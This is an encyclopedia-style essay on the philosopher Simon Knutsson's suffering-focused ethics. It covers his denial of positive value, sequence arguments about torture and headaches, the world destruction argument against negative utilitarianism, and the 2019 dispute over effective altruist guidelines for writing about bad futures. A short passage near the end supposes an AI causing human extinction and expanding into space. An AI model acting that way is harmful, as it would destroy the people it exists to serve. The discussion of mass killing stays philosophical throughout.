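# Simon Knutsson on suffering, extinction and longtermism

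## Knutsson's view of suffering and value

Simon Knutsson is a Swedish philosopher who argues that reducing severe suffering should come first in morality. He writes on value theory (what makes things better or worse), population ethics (the creation of new lives), and the chance that the future will hold far more suffering than the past. Much of his career has been outside universities. He was an analyst at GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities, and led Djurens parti, a Swedish political party for animals. He was also a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a group concerned with future suffering, but later broke with it. Stockholm University lists him as a doctoral student of Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist. He has been finishing that doctorate while working part-time for the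 Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation.

### The terms

Let P be the total positive well-being in an outcome and N the total negative well-being, where neither can fall below zero. Traditional utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available act results in a greater P − N. Negative utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available act results in a smaller N. Suppose one act leads to P = 100 and N = 10, and the only alternative leads to P = 20 and N = 5. A traditional utilitarian would choose the first act, because its P − N is 90 and the alternative's is 15. A negative utilitarian would choose the second because its N is smaller, even if the first act's P were a million.

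Negative utilitarianism is one form of suffering-focused ethics, which includes any moral view that gives foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. In their 2024 *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding stress how varied these views are. Some give P a little weight, and others add rights, duties or virtues. The Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, for instance, proposed an absolute prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so means someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering.

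Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The definition of existential risk presupposes that the future could hold positive value, meaning value that makes something good in itself and better than neutral, not merely less bad than something else. Knutsson denies that there is any positive value.

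### No experience above neutral

In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) denies outright that anything has positive value in itself, that any life has a positive quality, or that any experience is positive. He holds that adding sentient beings to a barren rock planet does not improve it, and that an empty world is the best possible world. If he is right, P in the letters above is always zero, so P − N equals −N and the two utilitarianisms rank every outcome the same way.

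In Knutsson's view, things can still be useful, and people can still become happier, in the sense of having less ache, boredom, loneliness or insecurity. Knutsson and Vinding do not deny that excitement and gladness exist. They treat "this feels great" as shorthand for something like "I am much better off than I could have been". They illustrate their view with a graph of one person's life. Such a graph is usually read as having a neutral line through the middle of the curve, with good periods above it and bad ones below. In their version, the only line is at the top, marked flawless, and the curve never reaches it.

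The fullest case for the part about experience is Knutsson's draft *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling* (2022, revised 2023). By hedonic level he means how an experience feels, apart from whether the person likes it or whether it is worth having. An undisturbed experience is free of everything on a long list. The list consists of 52 unpleasant feelings from an encyclopedia entry on hedonism, ache to vexation, and dozens that he adds, such as impatience, bothersome effort and feeling like an impostor. He claims that no experience has a higher hedonic level than an undisturbed one. He says he aims only to show that this claim is hard to refute, and he doesn't think he has proved it.

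Whenever Knutsson introspects, he finds some disturbance in his current experience, such as slight discomfort in his soles against the floor or serious discontent about some aspect of the world. He never finds anything he would call positive. He argues that every rise in hedonic level can be explained as a fall in disturbance, and that this also fits behaviour, since people who seem to chase pleasure may be escaping boredom or want. He adds that a theory with two kinds of state, disturbed and undisturbed, is simpler than one with three. He also cannot make sense of the idea that an experience could rank above one with nothing wrong with it.

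The idea is at least as old as Epicurus, who took happiness to result from the absence of bodily pain and mental disturbance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epicurus*, 2005). In one of his maxims, he held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is removed. Schopenhauer later held that pleasure is only relief. In an earlier essay, Knutsson (2019) defended a version inspired by Epicurus. On this view, tranquillity and painlessness are better than the active, "kinetic" pleasures, which have no value or negative value.

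Even if the draft's argument succeeded, it would not show that nothing has positive value, because it is about how experiences feel, and Knutsson says his claim is not about value. Someone could accept the draft's limit on how good experiences can feel and still think that knowledge or friendship makes the world better. Knutsson's main replies to that person are his judgement about empty space and his difficulty in seeing what could be better than flawless.

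### People who say they feel good

Most people will answer that they have had positive experiences. The draft takes an example from the philosopher Tim O'Keefe, in which someone hydrated, full and warm eats a chocolate and greatly enjoys it. The objection is that this person surely feels better than before, although nothing was wrong.

Knutsson disputes both halves of the example. A full, warm person may still be bored, restless or worried, and people often fail to recognise feelings they have. Someone can feel hungry without realising that it is hunger. People also get used to constant tension, and few practise introspection. Chocolate nearly always relieves some want or boredom, so people learn to think of it as lifting them, and they assume the same in the rare case where there was nothing to relieve. The comparison also relies on memory, since nobody has both experiences at once. He grants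 that chocolate tastes sweet and that pleasure may come with a "warm hum", but he denies that the hum puts anyone above zero.

These replies make the example less decisive than it looks, but several of them also count against Knutsson. He lists prior theories and expectations as a source of error in introspection, and his own theory could distort his introspection in the same way. To support reports of disturbance, he also cites the philosopher Christopher Hill, who holds that people's word should count for much more when they affirm an experience than when they deny one. That rule would also favor the person enjoying the chocolate, who is affirming a pleasure. Knutsson can fairly answer that he accepts the feeling and disputes only its place on the scale. But then introspection no longer settles the matter, and the argument depends on whether "above undisturbed" makes sense.

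Knutsson's best evidence comes from Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher with whom he published a conversation (Knutsson 2023). Thisdell reports that every experience he examines contains some disturbance, and that nothing he has felt, even on drugs, was better than the times he came closest to having none. He thinks a walker who sees a sunset and feels wonderful has just lost some suffering the walker hadn't noticed. He would score experience on a scale of 0, −1, −2 and so on, with no positive numbers. But he also thinks that disturbance reaches zero only when experience stops, so he has never had an undisturbed experience to compare with the others. Thisdell and a like-minded friend are a small sample, and Knutsson admits that a few reports do not show much. One of the people Knutsson consulted while drafting sometimes noticed no disturbance, for example in ordinary meditation.

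In correspondence, Vinding and later the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson raised a harder objection, which Vinding does not accept. If a person pays careful attention during a calm moment and finds nothing wrong, any remaining disturbance must be slight, so the moment might rate −2 on a scale where perfect undisturbedness is 0. If the best experience of the person's life feels better than that moment by 10, it rates +8. The exact numbers don't matter, as long as the gap between the calm moment and the best experience is larger than the gap between the calm moment and perfect undisturbedness.

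Knutsson has three replies. First, the objection compares the sizes of two differences, which requires more than ranking experiences, and he doubts that feelings can be measured that way. Second, people who come close to undisturbedness may find that no experience is better. Third, the unnoticed disturbances may be large, such as background hopelessness or hurt that colours everything. The third reply is the most interesting, but it also does the most to weaken his own case. If people can miss that much misery while looking for it, it is hard to see why Knutsson's failure to find anything positive should count for much.

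### Why he is not a negative utilitarian

Knutsson is not a negative utilitarian, though readers could easily take him for one because his 2019 paper in the journal *Inquiry* examines a well-known objection to that view. He sees no need for any theory that covers all acts, and he lists three ways in which such theories do harm, drawn almost entirely from watching consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone. Some accept a monstrous implication because they think every theory has some. Some absorb the theory until the monstrous act looks desirable. Others are unsure about plainly wrong acts because they cannot work out the overall consequences.

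He relies on a strong general priority to prevent extreme suffering, along with local principles and judgement about cases, rather than on a theory. One principle, which he borrows from the philosopher Clark Wolf, is that when people are miserable and could be helped, the right response is to help them, and creating extra happy people does not make up for their misery. He also counts more things as bad than N includes. He thinks confinement, humiliation, ruined lives and the ignoring of harm all make the world worse in themselves, though extreme suffering matters far more.

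Knutsson also thinks morality covers what he calls "how to be". A person should be considerate and honest, and not manipulative, and he considers this as fundamental as anything in morality. A negative utilitarian can recommend honesty too, but only as long as it minimises suffering, which depends on the circumstances. Knutsson asks the reader to imagine people who always act perfectly but have selfish motives and sadistic desires, and who would hurt others badly if they got the chance. He thinks something is morally wrong with these people, so morality must cover more than acts. He argues that consequences can't explain the rest either, since callousness and manipulation will sometimes have the best results. On his view, a manipulative act can be wrong even if it reduces suffering somewhat more than the honest alternative. Breaking a promise can be right when enough suffering is at stake,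 though he doesn't say how much is enough.

Knutsson and Vinding call the denial of positive value controversial and say their priority for suffering does not depend on it. Much of their case depends on the victims' own judgment and consent. Some people in agony judge that no good elsewhere could make up for it, and others, including animals, cannot judge or consent. Both writers consider it a moral failure to override the first group or to assume the agreement of the second. This argument is easier to agree with than the one about chocolate, but it covers less, because it does not apply to pain that someone accepts as worth it.

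Knutsson concedes that the direct case for his view is thin and soon comes down to what one finds reasonable, as he thinks it does for every moral view. He claims as one advantage that his view has no implausible implications, partly because it lacks a central principle that could generate them. A reader commenting on the essay online objected that most people think some of their experiences are good, so "no experience is positive" is itself an implausible implication. It is also a much stronger claim than the more common doubts about creating happy people or about whether agony can be outweighed. Another reader replied that plausible does not mean obvious at first glance, since slavery once seemed fine to many, and that Knutsson does accept that happiness is better for a person than unhappiness.

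The reply corrects a misreading, but the objection still applies to Knutsson's ranking of outcomes. He has few principles about right action, so he doesn't have to recommend terrible acts, but his ranking is perfectly general. Thomas Hurka, arguing against negative utilitarianism, imagines a choice between creating billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache, and creating nothing. He calls it absurd to prefer the second. If an empty world is the best possible and a toothache makes things worse, Knutsson must rank creating nothing higher. Knutsson and Vinding respond that intuitions about such cases may be biased, that rival theories do worse in other abstract choices, and that nobody can create worlds like this. The second point is probably the strongest, since traditional utilitarianism would accept any amount of torture for a large enough P, but none of the three makes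 it easier to believe that creating nothing is better.

### From torture to mild headaches

Denying positive value leaves open how to compare bad things with each other. Simple negative utilitarianism adds them up. If a year of torture counts for a million units and one mild headache for one unit, then a million and one headaches are worse than the torture. Many people who prioritize severe suffering hold instead that enough torture is worse than any number of mild headaches. The usual objection to this view is the sequence argument.

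Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, calls one bad inferior to another if some amount of the first is worse than any amount of the second. A sequence of bads might run from torture to terrible disease, severe headache, moderate headache and mild headache. If no bad in this sequence is inferior to the next, then enough of the next is always at least as bad. If, for illustration, a hundred times as much is enough, one year of torture is no worse than 100 years of the disease, 10,000 years of severe headache, a million years of moderate headache or 100 million years of mild headache, spread over as many people as necessary.

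The argument then assumes transitivity, meaning that if a is at least as bad as b, and b is at least as bad as c, then a is at least as bad as c. It follows that 100 million years of mild headache are at least as bad as the year of torture, and a slightly bigger multiplier would make them worse. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to name a link where the trade fails, for instance by claiming that some amount of severe headache is worse than any amount of moderate headache. Adding more links makes neighbouring kinds of suffering almost alike, and then no link seems like the right place for the trade to fail. The argument also assumes completeness, meaning that of any two amounts of suffering, at least one is at least as bad as the other.

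All this assumes that each statement is either true or false. Knutsson also tries the argument in many-valued logic, where truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, which suits his habit of thinking about moral claims in degrees of agreement. An argument is valid here if its conclusion is fully true whenever its premises are. Completeness is easy to restate in this logic, but transitivity can be restated in several ways. Let x be the degree to which a is at least as bad as b, y the degree for b and c, and z the degree for a and c. Each version of transitivity sets a minimum value for z.

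| Version of transitivity | What it requires of z | Valid against "torture is fully inferior to mild headache"? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic-sum | at least x + y − xy, if x and y are above 0 | Yes |
| Max | at least the larger of x and y, if both are above 0 | Yes |
| Weighted mean | at least some weighted average of x and y, if both are above 0 | Yes |
| Min | at least the smaller of x and y | Yes |
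| Product | at least x times y | Yes |
| Sensitive | above 0, if x and y are | Only with finitely many truth values |
| Weak min | at least the smaller of x and y, but only where neither comparison is truer in reverse | No, with four or more truth values |
| Δ (delta) | at least x + y − 1 | No, with three or more truth values |

The product version shows how the valid cases work. If torture is fully inferior to mild headache, then as the amount of torture grows, the degree z to which any amount of headache is at least as bad must fall towards 0. But if no link in the chain is fully inferior, each link holds at some fixed level above 0. Multiplying these levels gives a fixed positive number, which contradicts the fall towards 0. Sensitive transitivity requires only that z stay above 0, so with infinitely many truth values z can keep shrinking. Knutsson builds a model in which z equals 1/(2m)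 for m units of torture while each link stays at one half. Under the Δ version, two links at one half allow z to be 0, because ½ + ½ − 1 = 0.

A defender of the torture judgement can also weaken it slightly, for example by calling it true to degree 0.95. This doesn't help under the four strongest versions, because some link must then be inferior to a degree of at least 0.95. It can work under the product and sensitive versions if there are at least five truth values.

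Knutsson largely leaves the question of which version of transitivity is right for later work, but he argues against the strong ones. Suppose 100 units of one bad are at least as bad as 100 units of a very different bad to degree ¼, and those are at least as bad as 101 units of the first, again to degree ¼. Min-transitivity then makes 100 units of the first bad at least as bad as 101 units of the same bad to degree ¼, when the degree should be 0. The product version gives 1/16, which is also too high. Restricting transitivity to chains of three different bads removes the problem. Knutsson thinks the restricted product version may be acceptable, and it is the best way he sees to make a convincing sequence argument, though Vinding suggested to him that the restriction could look ad hoc.

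That route requires the defender to lower the degree from 1 to something like 0.95. Knutsson leaves open how implausible the worst link must then be, but his method of proof yields a minimum. With four links, the product version guarantees a link that is inferior to at least about degree 0.53, which is uncomfortable. With a hundred links, the guaranteed degree drops to about 0.03. This version of transitivity therefore guarantees almost nothing in sequence arguments, which need long chains so that neighbouring bads are nearly alike.

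## The world destruction argument

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that the theory implies it would be right to kill everyone, if someone could. Philosophers call this the world destruction argument, and Knutsson also calls it the elimination argument. He argues that traditional utilitarians are in no position to use it, but he doesn't try to show that negative utilitarianism escapes it.

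### From Hedenius to Ord

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the argument in 1955 against his own view that no amount of good can make up for some evils. R. N. Smart made it in English in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which also gave the theory its name. He was answering Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. The people now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before they died, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on Popper's formula the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thinks we would regard this as wicked. He adds that a utilitarian who also counts happiness can explain why by pointing to the enjoyment the weapon would cut off.

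Popper had listed two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and a "benevolent world-exploder" might violate both. Smart answers that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which cannot happen if the world is destroyed.

Knutsson first responded to the philosopher Toby Ord's version of the argument. Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) for friends in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He writes that a thorough negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering in everyday life. Most people want humanity to continue because they see positive value in it, and a strict negative utilitarian can't give that reason. Ord is "very sympathetic" to utilitarianism itself and objects only to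 treating suffering and happiness differently.

Ord discusses world destruction in only one paragraph of his essay, which has separate arguments against several versions of the theory. He argues that if only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether a utopia without suffering sinks to a life of muzak and potatoes. If happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering, we have a duty to ruin the utopia to spare one person a pinprick. Ord uses a sequence argument, like the one about torture and headaches, against the version on which happiness can outweigh suffering only below some threshold. His main argument covers every version, including those on which suffering merely counts for more. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each affects their well-being. If suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness,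 the trade is wrong even though it makes everyone better off.

### Knutsson's reply to Ord

Ord had written that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. In a 2016 reply that he later expanded, Knutsson lists several who supported it or something close to it, including Arrhenius and Bykvist, who described themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family". The list shows that Ord overstated his case, but most of the people on it hold weaker or mixed views. Arrhenius and Bykvist endorse the world destruction argument against strict negative utilitarianism.

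Knutsson answers that a threshold need not be sharp. People can call some men bald and others not without believing that a single hair makes the difference. The value of happiness could also have a ceiling. If the ceiling were a million units, happiness could outweigh half a million units of suffering but never two million.

He also doubts that Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre, trade suffering for happiness. They may involve no suffering, or they may prevent more of it later. His clearer example is someone who agrees to a short illness as a medical test subject and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. If negative utilitarianism implies that this is unwise, he thinks the implication is correct. His reply works well against the gym and bus examples. To answer the example of trading 5 units for 10, a negative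 utilitarian has to deny that the trade makes people better off, for instance by holding that suffering is worse for a person than equally strong happiness is good. That position is consistent, but it implies that people who are glad they made such a trade are wrong about their own lives.

Knutsson finds it "peculiar" that Ord uses the world destruction argument, because critics had made a very similar one against the kind of utilitarianism Ord favours. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, called it the Replacement Argument and reported that it was one reason many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism. According to the argument, a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy new people take their place, because P − N stays the same. If the new people would be slightly happier, and no better option is available, the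 killing becomes a duty.

### The 2019 paper

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) generalises this complaint. He argues that the world destruction argument gives no reason to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism, because similar arguments against traditional utilitarianism are at least as persuasive. He expects the same to hold for related theories such as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Anyone who uses the argument to support such a theory has to show that the theory is less vulnerable to similar arguments.

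This claim is comparative, so it can be true even if both theories are terrible. It matters to people who already like theories of this kind and are choosing among them. It doesn't make negative utilitarianism plausible, and it doesn't affect people who reject both theories, for example because they think killing everyone would violate rights whatever the results.

The paper compares five cases, all of which Knutsson adapts from earlier writers.

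| Case | What someone can do | Theory that makes it right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when the future would otherwise contain more negative than positive well-being | Traditional |
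| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, so that total well-being rises, perhaps only slightly | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total | Traditional |

J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, wrote that a traditional utilitarian could be a world-exploder only by being a pessimist like Schopenhauer. Knutsson points out that this is a mistake. The people alive today could be mostly happy and the total for the future could still be negative. The two replacement cases require no pessimism, only that something better is possible.

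As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose someone has three options.

| Option | P | N | P − N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everyone continue | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Kill everyone without replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under traditional utilitarianism, replacement is the best option because it has the highest P − N. Under negative utilitarianism, killing without replacement is best because it has the lowest N. If the only choice is between continuing and replacement, negative utilitarianism favors continuing, since its N is 40 rather than 60, while traditional utilitarianism still favors the killing. If the only choice is between continuing and killing without replacement, traditional utilitarianism favors continuing and negative utilitarianism favors the killing. A traditional utilitarian therefore can't say that negative utilitarianism allows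 killing everyone in every situation where traditional utilitarianism does, plus some others. Knutsson also thinks it is unclear what it would mean to say that one theory allows it in fewer possible situations, unless someone explains how to count them.

### Which killings are worse?

Utilitarians often defend their theory in smaller cases, such as the doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five, by arguing that the killing is less objectionable than it looks. Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians can say this about killing everyone more convincingly than other utilitarians can. His main reason is that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal, a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill, and killing in war to prevent more violence. Creating happier beings doesn't seem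 to him a good enough reason for such a serious act.

He seems right about replacement, but his examples support elimination much less well. The injured animal is better off dead, and the gunman is causing the danger, but most people on Earth want to live and aren't about to kill anyone. A closer parallel would be killing a healthy bystander to spare somebody else pain, and few people would call that the lesser evil.

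Knutsson also argues that ending life on Earth would be no great loss, since most sentient beings fare badly. He cites two experts who rated the lives of US farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave beef cattle 6, chickens raised for meat 3 and caged hens −8. Sara Shields, an animal welfare specialist, gave the same groups 2, −8 and −7, and gave fish −7. Knutsson calls these ratings judgement calls, and the two experts differ by 11 points on chickens raised for meat. Even if the lower ratings are right, they don't favour negative utilitarianism, because a traditional utilitarian who accepts them has the same reason to end those lives, unless the future holds enough happiness to outweigh the suffering.

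Critics can grant that negative and traditional utilitarianism both have terrible implications and still deny that these are equally bad. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that negative utilitarianism recommends extinction in especially repugnant circumstances, such as a utopia with a tiny remaining risk of extreme suffering, where everyone knows about the risk and wants to go on living. But the commenter accepted that traditional utilitarians shouldn't instantly reject a theory for recommending extinction, since their own theory might recommend it too, for example if the lives of wild insects turn out to be bad enough.

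This is probably the best objection to the paper. If a paradise has a P of a million and an N of 1, and no replacements are available, traditional utilitarianism requires preserving it and negative utilitarianism requires destroying it. Even if N were 0, negative utilitarianism would permit killing everyone, as long as nobody suffered. Knutsson can answer with Suboptimal Paradise, where traditional utilitarianism requires destroying a perfect world for a gain of one unit. That seems about equally monstrous, but it follows only if a better population could take over, whereas negative utilitarianism requires the destruction to prevent a single pinprick, even with no replacement.

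Softening negative utilitarianism doesn't help much, because the softer theory faces both objections. Someone who minimises suffering first and uses happiness to break ties would still choose killing without replacement in the illustration. If the replacements had an N of 40 instead of 60, this person would also prefer replacing everyone to letting the existing people live on.

Some traditional utilitarians accept replacement. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, Richard Ngo (2019) asked forum readers about Knutsson's cases. One replied that he would rather give up the intuition than the framework, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog later wrote, "I bite the bullet." In Ngo's thread, Knutsson warned that such answers are hard to interpret, because utilitarianism may require its supporters to say whatever has the best results. Utilitarians who accept replacement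 can't reject negative utilitarianism just because it would require someone to kill everyone. They have to argue that killing can be justified to increase happiness but not to prevent suffering, which is the kind of further argument Knutsson calls for in his paper.

They might instead argue that intuitions about killing to reduce suffering are more trustworthy than intuitions about killing to create happiness. Knutsson (2017) discussed this in an appendix he later cut from the paper, and he knew of no argument to that effect. A traditional utilitarian can say that nobody grasps how happy or numerous the replacements would be, but a negative utilitarian can say the same about the future victims of suffering. Either side can also restate its cases with fewer beings and ordinary human levels of well-being, and the cases remain disturbing.

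### Practice and ordinary rules

Unlike R. N. Smart's ruler, real people don't know exactly what such a weapon will do, and utilitarians often say that terrible acts are almost never optimal in practice. Knutsson thinks this defence helps the two theories about equally. Both give people strong reasons to compromise and respect what others want, since doing so will help them achieve more of their own goals.

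For a negative utilitarian, wild animals are another reason to doubt that extinction would reduce suffering. If only humans died out, there would be room for more wild animals and no humans to reduce their suffering. If all sentient life on Earth ended, beings that suffer could evolve again. If humanity survived and settled space, it might spread suffering to other planets, but it might also relieve suffering there, or cause less suffering than another civilisation that settled space instead.

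An AI that caused human extinction might expand into space and create vastly more sentient beings, which gives negative utilitarians a reason to fear it. A traditional utilitarian could welcome those beings if their lives were good enough. But a failure with AI could prevent enormous well-being or create enormous suffering, so Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best on that view too.

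Knutsson adds a more exotic argument that depends on a non-causal decision theory, under which a choice can matter as evidence as well as through its effects. If someone decides to kill everyone, this is some evidence that similar agents elsewhere will also do things that others abhor. A very large universe may contain enough such agents for this to count heavily against the killing. As far as he can see, both theories can use this argument equally well.

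Knutsson guesses that killing everyone is roughly as likely to become optimal on one theory as on the other. He gives no probabilities, and the considerations are so speculative that his guess deserves little weight. But his thesis depends only on the weaker claim that nobody has shown a clear difference in likelihood, which seems correct.

Carl Shulman, who doesn't identify as a utilitarian, argued in the forum thread that there is a difference between the two theories. Knutsson had asked about a ruler so powerful that other people's wishes no longer matter tactically. Shulman answered that even this ruler might be living in a simulation or might one day meet aliens. If the ruler would still be willing to commit atrocities despite such considerations, everyone else would have reason to keep people like that from gaining power. He thought this applied even more to negative utilitarians, because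 they don't treat any life as good in itself, even when the person living it values it. Knutsson replied that it is a problem for a theory if only speculation about simulations and aliens stops it from recommending mass killing, since new discoveries could undermine the speculation. His reply is fair, but it doesn't address Shulman's point about keeping such people out of power. If other people have more reason to fear negative utilitarians, the practical case for restraint isn't the same for both theories.

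Another defence is that good utilitarians don't calculate in most situations. They follow ordinary moral rules and develop decent characters, because this tends to have the best results, and decent people don't kill everyone. Knutsson objects that the theory's criterion of rightness stays the same, so killing everyone would still be right if it had the best results, even if no decent person would do it. The best dispositions also vary from person to person, and the best one for some president or dictator could include being prepared to kill. If utilitarians should ever stop and calculate, a choice with stakes this high is an obvious time to do it. These objections seem decisive, and they work equally well against both theories.

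### Adding consent

In the forum thread, Wei Dai imagined a variant without conflict between people. Almost all humans have become utilitarians when someone invents a way to replace them with happier beings, and they choose to be replaced. If this seems less repugnant than Suboptimal Earth, then the original cases are wrong partly because someone kills people who want to live, which neither form of utilitarianism counts as wrong in itself.

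Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), points out that some people have combined giving priority to suffering with values that forbid destroying the world. Knutsson's own morality, which isn't a form of utilitarianism, also allows this combination.

The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry has tried to build consent into negative utilitarianism. His *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) proposes a theory with two basic needs, the need not to suffer and the need to direct one's own life. He holds that frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first. When meeting one party's needs would frustrate another's, his theory does not settle the matter, and he leaves it to a wider ethical inquiry. He thinks that if all humans freely chose extinction, the choice would be rational but not a duty. If humanity chooses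 to continue, on his view, nobody has a duty to press a "Big Red Button" that would make it disappear, and people who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. Häyry extends some of this protection to animals because they seem to have an instinctive will to survive.

Häyry's theory avoids Smart's conclusion, but the way it does so is in tension with his discussion of having children. There, he counts future children separately, as individuals who would suffer without having agreed to exist. In the button case, he treats humanity as a single agent that accepts its own suffering. If he counted future children separately in that case too, their needs would conflict with those of people who want humanity to continue, and he would have to defer the case instead of concluding that there is no duty. Häyry also admits that deferral adds a constraint from outside standard utilitarianism.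 A traditional utilitarian could add a similar constraint and avoid the replacement argument, so Häyry's revision doesn't give negative utilitarianism an advantage.

Karim Akerma, an independent scholar, argues in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"* (2024) that the revision is unnecessary because suffering already includes what people feel when others override their choices. He wrongly accuses Häyry of reducing suffering to physical pain; Häyry repeatedly includes anguish. More radically, Akerma claims that a preference can be violated only while someone exists to have it, and concludes that if everyone vanished in an instant, nobody would be worse off. He accepts that on this view murdering one person in a robbery is more reprehensible than instantly abolishing the human race, a result he calls "grotesquely counterintuitive". He also accepts that instantly killing a suffering castaway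 would do him no harm, even if his diary said that he wanted to live, provided that nobody found out. Most people will take the castaway case as a reason to reject Akerma's premise. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't favour negative utilitarianism, because people who vanished in an instant to make room for happier beings would be no worse off either.

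## The dispute over how to write about a bad future

In July 2019, soon after the journal *Inquiry* accepted his paper on world destruction, Knutsson learned that effective altruist organisations had been working out how people should write about such ideas. He objected, left FRI, and in October published *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them* (Knutsson, 2019). In it, he accuses prominent people in both fields of one-sidedness, secrecy and a corrupting influence on research. He admits that he lacks conclusive evidence for some of his charges, and he mainly asks others to investigate.

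His most important example involves a grant of $1,000,000 and two sets of guidelines that were not public at the time. Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the money to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which ran FRI. EAF staff wrote one set of guidelines, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote the other. In his doctoral dissertation, Beckstead had defended the claim that if humanity may survive for millions of years or longer, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.

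### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

In *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) address people who write about s-risks or suffering-focused ethics. They worry that a reader might decide to cause human extinction or to sabotage efforts to prevent it. They think this is much more likely if the reader holds three beliefs at once:

- **Negative future:** on its current course, civilisation will probably produce more disvalue than value.
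- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** people should always maximise expected value as they see it, whatever common sense or the majority thinks.
- **Taking ideas seriously:** people should act on their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to do so.

The authors already discourage unilateralism, but they expect some people to adopt it anyway. They don't want to discourage taking ideas seriously, because they consider it a core idea of effective altruism. They therefore ask writers to do less to promote the belief that the future will probably be bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader in a thousand accepts unilateralism and takes ideas seriously, and that an essay with 10,000 readers convinces a tenth of them, evenly spread, that the future will probably be bad. Of the 1,000 readers convinced, one would then hold all three beliefs and be dangerous.

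The authors therefore recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They apply this to all public communication, including personal blogs and scholarly publications. They say anyone who still wants to discuss the deeper questions should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against pessimistic views and, where appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept those arguments. They suggest circulating some texts privately among researchers instead of putting them online. They say they are not asking anyone to lie or distort their views, and that a writer who can't reconcile cooperation with honesty should "side with honesty".

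That instruction protects writers from having to state things they don't believe, but it does little to prevent omissions. A researcher who expects a terrible future could publish only on practical measures, without writing anything false, and readers would not learn of that expectation. The omission would be especially large for Knutsson. If nothing has positive value, as his theory of value holds, any future with suffering contains more disvalue than value, so EAF was discouraging him from stating a direct consequence of his theory.

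EAF's text also links to Knutsson's paper *The world destruction argument*. The link appears where the authors warn that content may be particularly risky if it praises efforts to increase extinction risk, makes the option of destroying the world salient, or suggests methods. The paper is apparently an example of making the option salient. The authors encourage writers to "reconsider publication" if such ideas are at the core of a text. If so, they were suggesting that the paper might be better left unpublished, although a philosophy journal had accepted it and Knutsson gives negative utilitarians several reasons in it not to try to destroy the world. He doesn't mention the link in his essay, but it supports his complaint better than much of what he does mention.

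### What each side had to do

Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for longtermists who mainly want to prevent extinction. Five organisations endorsed it, including Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where Beckstead was a trustee. Carl Shulman and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord also endorsed it. Knutsson had criticised Ord's essay against negative utilitarianism.

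| Subject | Vollmer and colleagues, to suffering-focused writers | Beckstead, to longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| How good the future will be | Avoid promoting the belief that it will probably be bad overall | Acknowledge that it may contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| Disputed ethics | Include some of the best arguments against your own position | Point out assumptions the other side may reject, such as that future lives will be good on average |
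| The other side's priorities | Consider acknowledging the value of reducing extinction risk and ensuring a flourishing future | Mention ways to reduce astronomical suffering, if this seems helpful and the audience is receptive |
| Withholding work | Reconsider publishing if risky ideas are at the core of the text | No such request |
| Conflicts with the truth | Side with honesty | Side with promoting the truth, and don't cite work that doesn't deserve it |

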